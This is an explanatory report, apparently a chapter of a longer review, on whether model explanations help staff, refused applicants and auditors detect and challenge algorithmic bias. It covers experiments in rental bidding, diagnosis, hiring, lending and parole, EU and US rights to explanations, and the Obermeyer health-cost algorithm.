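Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, measured the decisions of 459 crowd workers who played travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York on behalf of clients. A lower bid earned them more, but a bid below the host's secret asking price earned nothing, so they had to guess that price. Everyone except a control group had a model's help for the first ten bids. Some got a model with a strong bias against Black hosts, and others got a nearly unbiased one. Some in each group also saw SHAP values as coloured highlights on the listing. For the biased model, these highlights consistently showed that the host being Black lowered the predicted price by a relatively large amount.

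Explanations made participants' bids less fair to Black hosts, even though the evidence of bias was on the screen. One test used two nearly identical listings, one with a Black host and one with a white host. Without explanations, the median participant bid the same for both. With explanations, the median participant bid 3.6% of the client's budget less for the Black host's listing, or about $7 on a $200 budget. Across all ten bids, explanations raised the median gap from 1.1% to 2.3%. These figures combine results from both models. The model's own bias affected the gap more than explanations did. The median gap was 0.4% with the nearly unbiased model and 8.2% with the biased one.

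The design of the task makes this result less surprising. Black hosts in the data asked for less than white hosts with comparable listings, $135 on average against $162, and participants earned money by guessing correctly, so a highlight on the host's race may have looked like a useful tip. The researchers similarly suggest that explanations led people to see the bias as a hidden pattern the model had found. They report participants' bids but not their opinions, so it is unclear whether participants overlooked the bias or noticed it and used it.

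Participants' bids were less biased than the model's predictions, and when participants made ten more bids without the model, the groups no longer differed significantly. Ten bids without feedback may have been too few for participants to adopt the model's bias.

Medical training does not seem to offer much protection against biased predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Half the clinicians also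 got an explanation, a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that the model relied on.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be slightly harmful or large enough to recover more than half the loss. The study therefore shows that heatmaps did not eliminate the loss, but it is less conclusive about whether they helped a little.

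*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, describes one of the biased models, which predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs such as low bone density. A heatmap only shows which parts of an image a model used, so to detect the bias, a clinician would have had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, recall that thin bones are associated with old age, and infer that the model was using age as a shortcut. The experiment also measured accuracy across all patients rather than the difference between older and younger ones, so it is as much about bad advice as about unfair treatment.

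### The same advice with different reasons

People can also make fairer decisions without getting better at spotting the model's mistakes. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) reports a study in which 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. The task is a simplified version of how recruitment software searches for candidates online. Everyone received the same 14 recommendations from the model, eight of them correct. The six mistakes followed gender stereotypes, with three women professors labelled as teachers and three men teachers labelled as professors.

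The groups differed only in the explanations they saw. One saw none, a second saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "students", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife". The researchers had trained a separate model on each vocabulary and picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so both sets of highlights were real explanations.

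| | No explanation | Job words | Gender words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap between women and men professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |
| Average fairness rating, out of 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

Highlighting gender words halved the gap, but accuracy did not improve because participants overrode correct recommendations as well as incorrect ones. When the model labelled a woman as a teacher, they became more likely to call her a professor, whether or not she was one. When job words were highlighted instead, participants accepted more of the stereotyped recommendations, and the gap grew.

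Two strategies that require no judgement provide a baseline for these figures. Someone who accepted every recommendation would mistake three of the four women professors for teachers and none of the three men, a gap of 75 points, and would be right 57% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin for each biography would on average have no gap and be right 50% of the time. People can therefore narrow the gap by relying less on a biased model, without detecting where it goes wrong. That may still be worthwhile, since mistakes would fall more evenly on women and men.

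The fairness ratings are more troubling because participants rated one of the two explained models a full point fairer for the words it highlighted, even though both gave identical advice with identical mistakes. These ratings influenced, or at least correlated with, how often participants overrode the model. Those who rated it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it fairest overrode 31%, but the balance of good and bad overrides was the same at every rating. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by designing explanations that hide sensitive inputs.

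### Proxies and disclosure

Gender words are easy to recognise, but many real models have no such inputs and discriminate through proxies. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations. Its 350 participants predicted whether applicants for small online loans would repay on time. All saw a model's recommendation, and some also saw a bar chart of how each input had influenced it. The model used gender for some participants and the applicant's university for the rest, with attendance at a women's college counting against the applicant.

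The researchers added genders and universities to real loan records. Each participant judged ten applicants, five women and five men. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men, so the women's rate was two-thirds of the men's. Participants then answered questions about the model's fairness and received a disclosure that it had failed the "80% rule". Some of those who had seen universities also got a chart of how strongly each one was associated with women or men. The participants then judged ten more applicants.

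The table shows the statistically significant changes. For indirect bias, "disclosure" means participants learned about both the disparity and the link between universities and gender.

| Change | Recognition of direct bias | Recognition of indirect bias | Gender parity, direct bias | Gender parity, indirect bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | Better | No change | Worse | Worse |
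| Adding disclosure, without explanations | No change | Better | No change | No change |
| Adding disclosure, with explanations | No change | Better | No change | Better |
| Adding both, compared with neither | Better | Better | No change | No change |

Explanations helped participants notice the direct bias but not the indirect one, as would be expected, since a bar labelled "gender" is suspicious while one labelled "university" looks like an ordinary fact about a borrower. Surprisingly, explanations led participants to accept fewer women in both situations, even the one where they made participants more aware that the model was unfair.

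Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Without explanations, people who mentioned universities relied on their own impressions of them. With explanations, some adopted the model's assessment, and its gender bias looked like a fact about the quality of a school. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

Disclosure undid some of this harm. Once participants knew about the disparity and the women's colleges, those who saw explanations accepted more women, but their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Disclosure without explanations made people more aware of the indirect bias but didn't change their decisions. Goyal and colleagues think this is because participants still could not tell which recommendations to overturn.

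The last row of the table matters most to an organisation deciding whether to provide explanations and disclosure. Giving people both, rather than neither, made them better at recognising bias but no better at correcting it. Disclosure roughly offset the harm done by the explanations.

No group completed the second round without first being told about the disparity, so practice, or having just answered questions about fairness, could account for part of the change. With only ten applicants, a single decision can also change the parity measure a lot. A participant who accepts one more woman than the model did moves from two-thirds to exact parity. Explanations made participants more accurate, but the researchers had assigned genders to the loan records so that women were late more often, which meant that going along with the bias improved a participant's score.

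### Showing the disparity itself

If explanations of single cases hide group disparities, a designer could put the disparity on the screen. Two experiments from 2026 tried this.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They invented 10,000 candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency, so they knew which biases were present. For any group, the dashboard showed four fairness measures and a combined score. Two measures compared how often the system suggested vacancies to different groups. The third measured whether similar candidates got the same result, and the fourth counted how many results would flip if a candidate's protected attribute changed. The home page displayed the three groups with the worst scores.

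The participants were 35 human resources (HR) staff and 35 job seekers. They were asked to choose an attribute and name the group that suffered the most bias, and 42 of the 70 (60%) answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and only four named the wrong group. The 60% figure is a fairly strict estimate of how many could find the disadvantaged group because it counts unclear answers as incorrect, although the task mostly required reading the dashboard.

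The same people did poorly on a test of how the measures worked, with a median score of 39.6% before they used the dashboard and 43.2% afterwards. Neither test scores nor confidence predicted who found the disadvantaged group. The best predictor was time spent on the tasks. Participants who were already familiar with fairness measures tended to feel that they understood the tool (a correlation of 0.51), but that feeling was only weakly correlated with actual understanding (0.26). Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people can use such a tool to spot a disparity, but that it would be unsafe to let them choose between fairness measures or justify a policy based on one session.

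Participants learned who loses out because the dashboard stated the answer, but they learned much less about why. When they had to look for what else might have influenced the bias, only ten of the 70 used the page designed for this, and some of those who praised the page could not interpret its diagram. The participants did not make any decisions about candidates.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) measured the decisions of 48 participants, half of them Black and half white, who granted or denied parole to fictional candidates. The researchers used the same criminal histories for Black and white men and women, so that no group was more likely to re-offend. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart showing the size and direction of the AI's supposed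 ethnic bias and how much each input contributed to it.

The researchers scripted the recommendations rather than using an AI model. They made the recommendations right half the time for every group and produced the bias figures with a random number generator, so a participant who believed a bias warning and adjusted for it would have been correcting for a bias that did not exist. The experiment can therefore show that a bias display changes behaviour, but not that it helps anyone detect bias in a real system.

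The researchers calculated the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates. This gap averaged 26.6 percentage points when people worked alone, 16.7 with recommendations, and 11.1 with both recommendations and the chart. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The number of decisions also changed between conditions, which alone could produce this pattern, so the smaller gaps may not reflect a gain in fairness.

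| | Decisions per person | Racial gap in accuracy | Gap between the sexes | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| With recommendations and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

The last column shows the average gap expected by chance among people who have no bias and are right 60% of the time. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates will show a gap of 25 points if they get one more right in one group than in the other. Because the measure ignores direction, these chance gaps don't cancel out across participants, but they shrink as each person makes more decisions. All six observed gaps are close to the chance figure or below it.

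Daish and colleagues report that they simulated the effect of the unequal numbers before the experiment and found it non-significant, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. Another warning sign is that the gap between the sexes fell by about as much as the racial gap, although the chart was only about ethnicity. Chance would easily explain that. Comparing the same number of decisions in each condition would be a simple way to check.

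The average share of parole denials that were correct also rose with the chart, from 45% to 63%, but the lower figure is probably a product of averaging individual scores. Half the candidates had re-offended, so people who were right in 60% of all their decisions must, taken together, have been right in more than half their denials. The average can fall below half if some people deny parole to hardly anyone, which is more likely with eight decisions than with 32.

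Participants correctly read the size of the bias shown in the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. The researchers call this a high degree of understanding, but that overstates the result, since four in ten answers about whom the bias harmed were wrong, even though a video had just explained the chart. People also found the system harder to use with the chart, and they followed its recommendations about as often as before (57% of the time, compared with 59%).

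### Why noticing bias does not lead to correcting it

Across these experiments, people think less of a model when its explanation shows a protected attribute, but they mostly accept a university or a patch of bone as ordinary evidence. In effect, they judge fairness by whether the model relies on a forbidden input, the same shortcut that Deck and colleagues found in the research literature. In the biography experiment, this shortcut led people to give different ratings to two models that made exactly the same mistakes.

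Counting cases would not have helped participants much. With the five women and five men in the loan experiment, an even-handed model that approved half of all applicants would approve unequal numbers of women and men about three times out of four. Participants who saw universities instead of genders could not even count approvals by gender reliably. The disclosure was no stronger as evidence, because its figures covered the same ten applicants, but it stated that the model had failed a fairness test, and the chart of universities showed which input to suspect. That is probably why disclosing the disparity and the proxy link could help with indirect bias when explanations could not.

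However, a loan officer who knows that a model approves too few women still has to decide which individual women it has wrongly refused. An explanation should help, because the officer can mentally remove the bar for gender or university and see whether the remaining reasons still point to refusal. Some of the loan participants did this. Others, even after the disclosure, agreed with refusals that would have become approvals if they had ignored the biased input.

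Over-reliance probably accounts for much of this. An explanation of a biased recommendation usually contains several acceptable reasons alongside the biased one, and together they make the recommendation more persuasive. People who already trusted AI more relied more on the biased loan model and were less likely to recognise its indirect bias. Disclosure weakened the effect of trust but did not change everyone's mind. After learning that the model discriminated, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

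That comment shows that some people do not regard the bias as a fault. Like the third of workers who had no objection to using race to predict crime, this participant had the relevant information and drew a different conclusion from it. A clearer chart would not change their mind. An organisation that wants its staff to correct for a disparity needs a policy that tells them it considers the disparity wrong and what they should do about it.

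The people in these experiments were usually fairer than the models they worked with. Goyal and colleagues found this in every condition, as did Wang, Liang and Yin for the rental bids. Keeping a human in the process therefore seems to lessen the effect of a model's bias, but explanations often reduced this benefit by drawing people's decisions closer to the model's.

Disclosure requires somebody to measure the disparity and identify the proxy first, so the staff who are told about them are not the ones who detect the bias. An organisation that knows this much about its model might do better to fix it. Disclosure makes most sense when that is impossible, for instance when a deployer rents the model from a provider and cannot alter it.

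### Professionals and real systems

Most participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar work for small payments. The biography task took most people less than 15 minutes, and the longest sessions lasted just over an hour. No loan, parole hearing or job depended on the answers. Experienced staff might do better because they know which inputs are suspicious and are accountable for their decisions. They might also do worse because they have a queue of cases and may have seen the model be right for months.

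The little evidence on professionals gives no strong reason to expect them to notice bias. The clinicians became less accurate when they used a biased model, even with the heatmaps. HR staff did no better than job seekers on the dashboard, and staff with more years of experience were no more likely to find the disadvantaged group.

Medicine has the most research on how professionals use explanations, but it is mostly about accuracy. A review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of methodological bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the gain from the explanation was not significant. *The effect of medical explanations from large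 language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists received a bare diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. It also compares overall accuracy, not accuracy for different groups of patients.

None of the experiments on bias followed loan officers, parole boards or recruiters as they used a deployed system. Such a study would need a system whose bias an audit had already measured, and an organisation willing to give explanations to some staff and withhold them from others. The researchers would then have to record three outcomes for the same staff: whether they thought the system was unfair, whether they could name the group it disadvantaged, and whether qualified applicants from that group fared any better. The last outcome is the hardest to measure in lending, because a bank does not learn whether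 the people it refused would have repaid.

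## Can a person refused by an automated system use the explanation to challenge bias?

People refused by an automated system have a stronger reason to look for bias than the staff who use it, and they often have a legal right to an explanation. In the EU, that right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Credit agencies and their critics have disputed the meaning of that phrase in court.

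### From refusal to judgment

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

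The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If the judges had accepted SCHUFA's argument that only the lender made a decision, nobody would have had to explain the refusal. SCHUFA would have had no decision to explain, and the lender would not normally know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Wiesbaden court then had to examine whether German law provided a valid exception to the prohibition on such decisions, according to Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023), a law firm's briefing.

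In the second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency pleaded trade secrecy, and in October 2019 a federal court ruled against the agency. It had told CK only that its method gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her also indicated very good credit, a clear sign that its information was wrong.

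The 2019 ruling was final, but the agency gave CK no more information, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert listed the personal data the agency had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value assigned to each of her factors, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check its answer.

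The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gave people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK, the person refused, how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

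The two standards differ considerably for someone who suspects bias. With the formula and her own values, CK could have seen directly whether the agency scored her sex. A what-if answer would show this only if it covered a change of sex. CK could argue that it must, since the judgment refers to the data the agency took into account, but the judges did not specify which changes an answer has to include. The list of scores was the only item that concerned other people, and a regulator or court would now see it first. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK won her case about a €10 contract.

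### Which rights apply now

The GDPR right applies today. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a further right. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, and can ask the lender to review the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if the decision is not fully automated. Borrowers rely on the national law that implements the directive.

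The position under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, is less clear. Article 86, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. It therefore applies even when a human has the final say. The affected person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless another EU law already provides that right.

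The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, did not change the wording of Article 86 but probably delayed its effect. Most of the act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). But under the amendment, the rules that classify these systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, a deployer could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The amended act also exempts systems already in use on that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. On a plain reading, a private lender that keeps its old scoring model might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

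In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't simply reply that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The act also doesn't require the lender to reconsider. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule on disparate impact leaves the duty to give reasons in place, because Congress wrote it into the act, but makes the reasons less useful against indirect bias. A woman may still learn that her employment history counted against her, but the bureau no longer accepts that the unequal effect on women could by itself violate the act.

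Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. As enacted, it required organisations that use AI in important decisions, such as loans, jobs and housing, to tell people the main reasons for an adverse decision, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where feasible. The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while it considered changes, so the 2024 text may not match what a Colorado resident can claim today.

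### Getting a yes next time, or overturning the no

An explanation can satisfy any of these laws and still be useless for challenging bias, because people want explanations for different purposes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three purposes. Justification concerns whether an organisation should be using the model at all. It depends on evidence that experts have to produce about everyone the model affects, such as its accuracy in different groups. Recourse means advice on how to get a better decision next time. Contestation means challenging the decision already made, and the person needs information that gives them a basis for demanding that the organisation revoke it.

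Huang and Grote set a fairly low bar for contesting a decision. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, and need not prove that the decision was wrong.

Recourse advice is based on the assumption that the model was right and the applicant should adapt, whereas a person contesting a decision assumes that something went wrong, possibly something the organisation would prefer to keep quiet. Contesting a decision also requires different facts. Good recourse advice mentions only what people can change, which excludes most protected attributes. A developer who filters out impractical counterfactuals will therefore remove many that could expose bias.

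Nobody can shorten a past career gap, for example, so a letter designed for recourse would advise the refused loan applicant discussed earlier to earn £42,500. She would not learn that a shorter gap would also have got her the loan. The advice would be accurate and perhaps helpful, but it would steer her away from the career gap, which is the only input worth disputing.

### What each kind of error looks like to the applicant

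Huang and Grote consider several kinds of error and ask whether a counterfactual explanation would give the person grounds for a challenge. The first is discrimination, and their example is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would help Behm, since otherwise he couldn't claim that he was rejected because of the test. But he would also have to show that his illness caused the poor result and that it had little bearing on the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support him, but another applicant given the same explanation might have no such evidence.

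A counterfactual about a protected attribute needs much less support. An applicant who learns "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" has good reason to demand a review. Huang and Grote argue that this holds even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have led to an interview. They add that the statement concerns only this applicant and does not prove that the model harms the whole group. A model with similar results for every group may still discriminate against one person.

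Some direct bias appears only when two attributes change together. Suppose a lender's rule adds three points for white applicants and three for men, and a Black woman scores 53 against a cut-off of 58. Changing either her race or her sex would raise her score to 56, and the lender would still refuse her. Changing both would raise it to 59, and she would get the loan. If the lender told her only the outcome of each single change, and not the scores, she would wrongly conclude that neither attribute mattered. Checking every combination of changes takes seven tests for three yes-or-no attributes and 31 for five.

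Another kind of error occurs when a pattern that holds for most people doesn't fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model flags as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat or dairy. Vegan diets are often low in iron, so the pattern is reasonable, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. The explanation gives him grounds for a challenge if he knows enough about iron, anaemia and his condition to recognise the mistake. A recent immigrant refused because of a short credit history could object in the same way, and would need less expertise.

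Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find errors in an applicant's data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. She would discover the error if the explanation gave the debt-to-income ratio she needed and she could see that hers was already lower. If it mentioned her savings instead, she would not. It is simpler for the bank to show applicants the data it holds and ask them to check it. The GDPR already gives people access to their own data, separately from any explanation.

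Seeing the file can also expose bias in the records. A mother who saw hers might notice at once that her branch had wrongly recorded payment breaks during parental leave as missed payments. Being told that she needed fewer missed payments would be more likely to puzzle her or make her think she had forgotten a bill.

### Proxies require other people's cases

Indirect bias is much harder for one person to contest. Under the career-gap rule, the lender would also have refused a man with the applicant's record, and she cannot learn from her own file that women at this lender tend to have much longer gaps. Huang and Grote mention proxies only briefly because they focus on what an individual can show about an individual decision.

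European discrimination law makes a similar distinction. For direct discrimination, the EU's directives on race and sex let a person compare their treatment with how the organisation would treat someone else, who can be hypothetical. A counterfactual that changes only the protected attribute is therefore close to the evidence the law requires. To show indirect discrimination, the applicant needs information about other people.

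However, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the directives require the organisation to show that it did not discriminate. If she knew that the lender had refused her because of her career gap, she could combine this with official statistics on how often women and men interrupt their careers. This might be enough to shift the burden of proof to the lender, although the lender could reply that its own applicants differ from the general population. The explanation would not reveal the disparity itself, but she could use it to work out which statistics to look up.

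### Letting applicants ask the questions

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had a good case for recommending counterfactuals in 2017. An organisation can produce them without explaining the model's internal workings, and most people can understand them. They also disclose much less than a formula does, so a company has a weaker excuse for refusing them. That matters when trade secrecy can delay an answer for years, as it did for CK. The what-if answer the CJEU was prepared to accept in 2025 is close to what the three researchers proposed. The three also favoured giving people several counterfactuals instead of one. Much of the trouble Huang and Grote describe comes from letting the organisation choose which counterfactual the person sees.

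Their remedy is to let each applicant choose a limited number of what-if questions to ask the model. Applicants could also receive a model card, a short document on the model's purpose, test results and limits, expanded to show which inputs matter most on average. Ideally, a case worker who understood the system and the law would help them. The applicant refused by the career-gap lender could learn a lot from three questions.

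| What if... | Score | Decision | What she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| my recorded sex were male? | 53 | Refused | The rule did not use her sex directly |
| I earned £42,500? | 58 | Approved | How to get a loan next time |
| my career gap were 0.2 years? | 61.4 | Approved | The gap cost her the loan |

This is better than a letter that contains only the second row, because the lender can no longer pick the explanation that suits it best. Applicants can also use what they know about their own lives to decide what to ask.

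Applicants can find bias more easily if the answers include the score. The Black woman in the earlier example would then need only one question to find the three-point bonus for white applicants. But scores also make the model easier to copy. The career-gap rule contains three numbers, and an applicant who knew her own score could work out all three from two more answers. Real models are harder to copy, but people have reconstructed models from their answers, which can also leak sensitive data. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit on the number of questions, although more questions would give applicants a better chance of finding an error.

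A bigger weakness is that the organisation suspected of bias supplies the answers. The agency that had assessed CK as not creditworthy gave her information that suggested very good credit. An applicant with ten what-if answers would be no better able than CK to tell whether they came from the model that had refused her. The scheme would have to require organisations to keep the model version and data behind each refusal, and a regulator would have to rerun the questions sometimes.

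Applicants also have to know what to ask. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder but might not have realised that it could affect a personality test. This is the main reason for having case workers, who would be expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable. They also assume a fully automated decision. If a loan officer overrode the model, a what-if answer could not explain why. Their proposal is a philosophical argument rather than a trial, so we don't yet know how well real applicants would use their questions.

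Case workers could compare cases, which applicants cannot do alone. If many women came to them with refusals that depended on a career gap, and hardly any men did, they would have a reason to suspect the rule. But women might simply be more willing to ask for help, and case workers could not calculate approval rates because people who got their loans would not come to them. Someone would have to examine the approvals too. The CJEU has confirmed that a regulator or court can see other people's data when an explanation depends on it, but CK's dispute was about whether her explanation was accurate, not about whether the agency treated women and men alike. An applicant who suspects a proxy would still have to persuade the regulator to make that comparison.

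## What can an auditor establish from explanations?

An auditor who works for a regulator, a court, a university or the company itself may see thousands of cases, while an applicant sees only one, so the auditor can compare groups. How much explanations help depends on the stage of the audit. The example is again the lender that subtracts 3 points for each year of career gap.

### The stages of an audit

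The auditor first obtains the lender's records for some period, which show each applicant's inputs, score, sex and decision, and whether those who got a loan repaid it. The auditor then measures disparities by comparing approval rates for women and men overall and, as far as the records allow, among people who would repay. Outcome data are enough for this step.

Then the auditor varies inputs in matched cases. At the lender, changing only the recorded sex does not change the score, but changing the career gap from the women's average to the men's raises the score by 4.8 points. The auditor observes these effects directly in the model's output, without using an explanation method.

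Matched tests can underestimate discrimination. Kusner and Loftus give an example in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A researcher might send health-care professionals two patient profiles, one with a name common among Chinese Americans and one with a name common among African Americans. If the treatment recommendations match, the researcher can rule out names as a source of bias. But few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so the experiment can miss other sources of bias. Changing the sex field at the lender has the same weakness, because it holds the career gap fixed.

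The auditor next has to find the inputs responsible for the disparity. Explanations add most at this step. An auditor can try everything when there are only two inputs, but 300 inputs make 44,850 pairs to change for each applicant, and bias may depend on combinations. Feature attributions averaged by sex would put the career gap on a shortlist, and the auditor could then vary that input to test it.

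In the last stage, the auditor examines the model's target. Explanations of a score are little help here because they describe how the model reached its prediction, not whether it predicts the right thing. The auditor needs documents that define the target and data on another outcome to compare it with.

### The health-cost algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a case in which a faulty target was the whole problem. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

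The researchers obtained records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. They had each patient's risk score, the insurance data used to calculate it, and the patient's later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

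Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, against 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. To measure the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

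The algorithm did not use race. It predicted a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and those costs were nearly the same for Black and white patients with similar scores. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on barriers that keep poorer patients from using care even when they have insurance, and on distrust and bias between doctors and Black patients. An algorithm that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate Black patients' needs.

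So outcome data are enough to detect a disparity only if they include the right outcome. An auditor who had only cost records would have passed this algorithm.

The researchers then trained three models in the same way, again without race, but each on a different target, and compared the top 3% of patients each selected.

| Training target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
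|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these targets as a measure of who would benefit, and the models differ only moderately in how well they predict. But the Black share of the selected group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

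Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the model's inputs and training process but changing the target to a mixture of health and costs. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

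SHAP would have given race a contribution of zero. A perfect explanation of the other inputs would have shown why the model expected a patient to be expensive. A sharp reader who noticed that past spending ranked high among the contributions might have asked whether spending reflects need, but would have needed the health records to find out. Inputs still matter when the target is flawed, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to this case to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients are selected.

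### Auditing one hiring decision at a time

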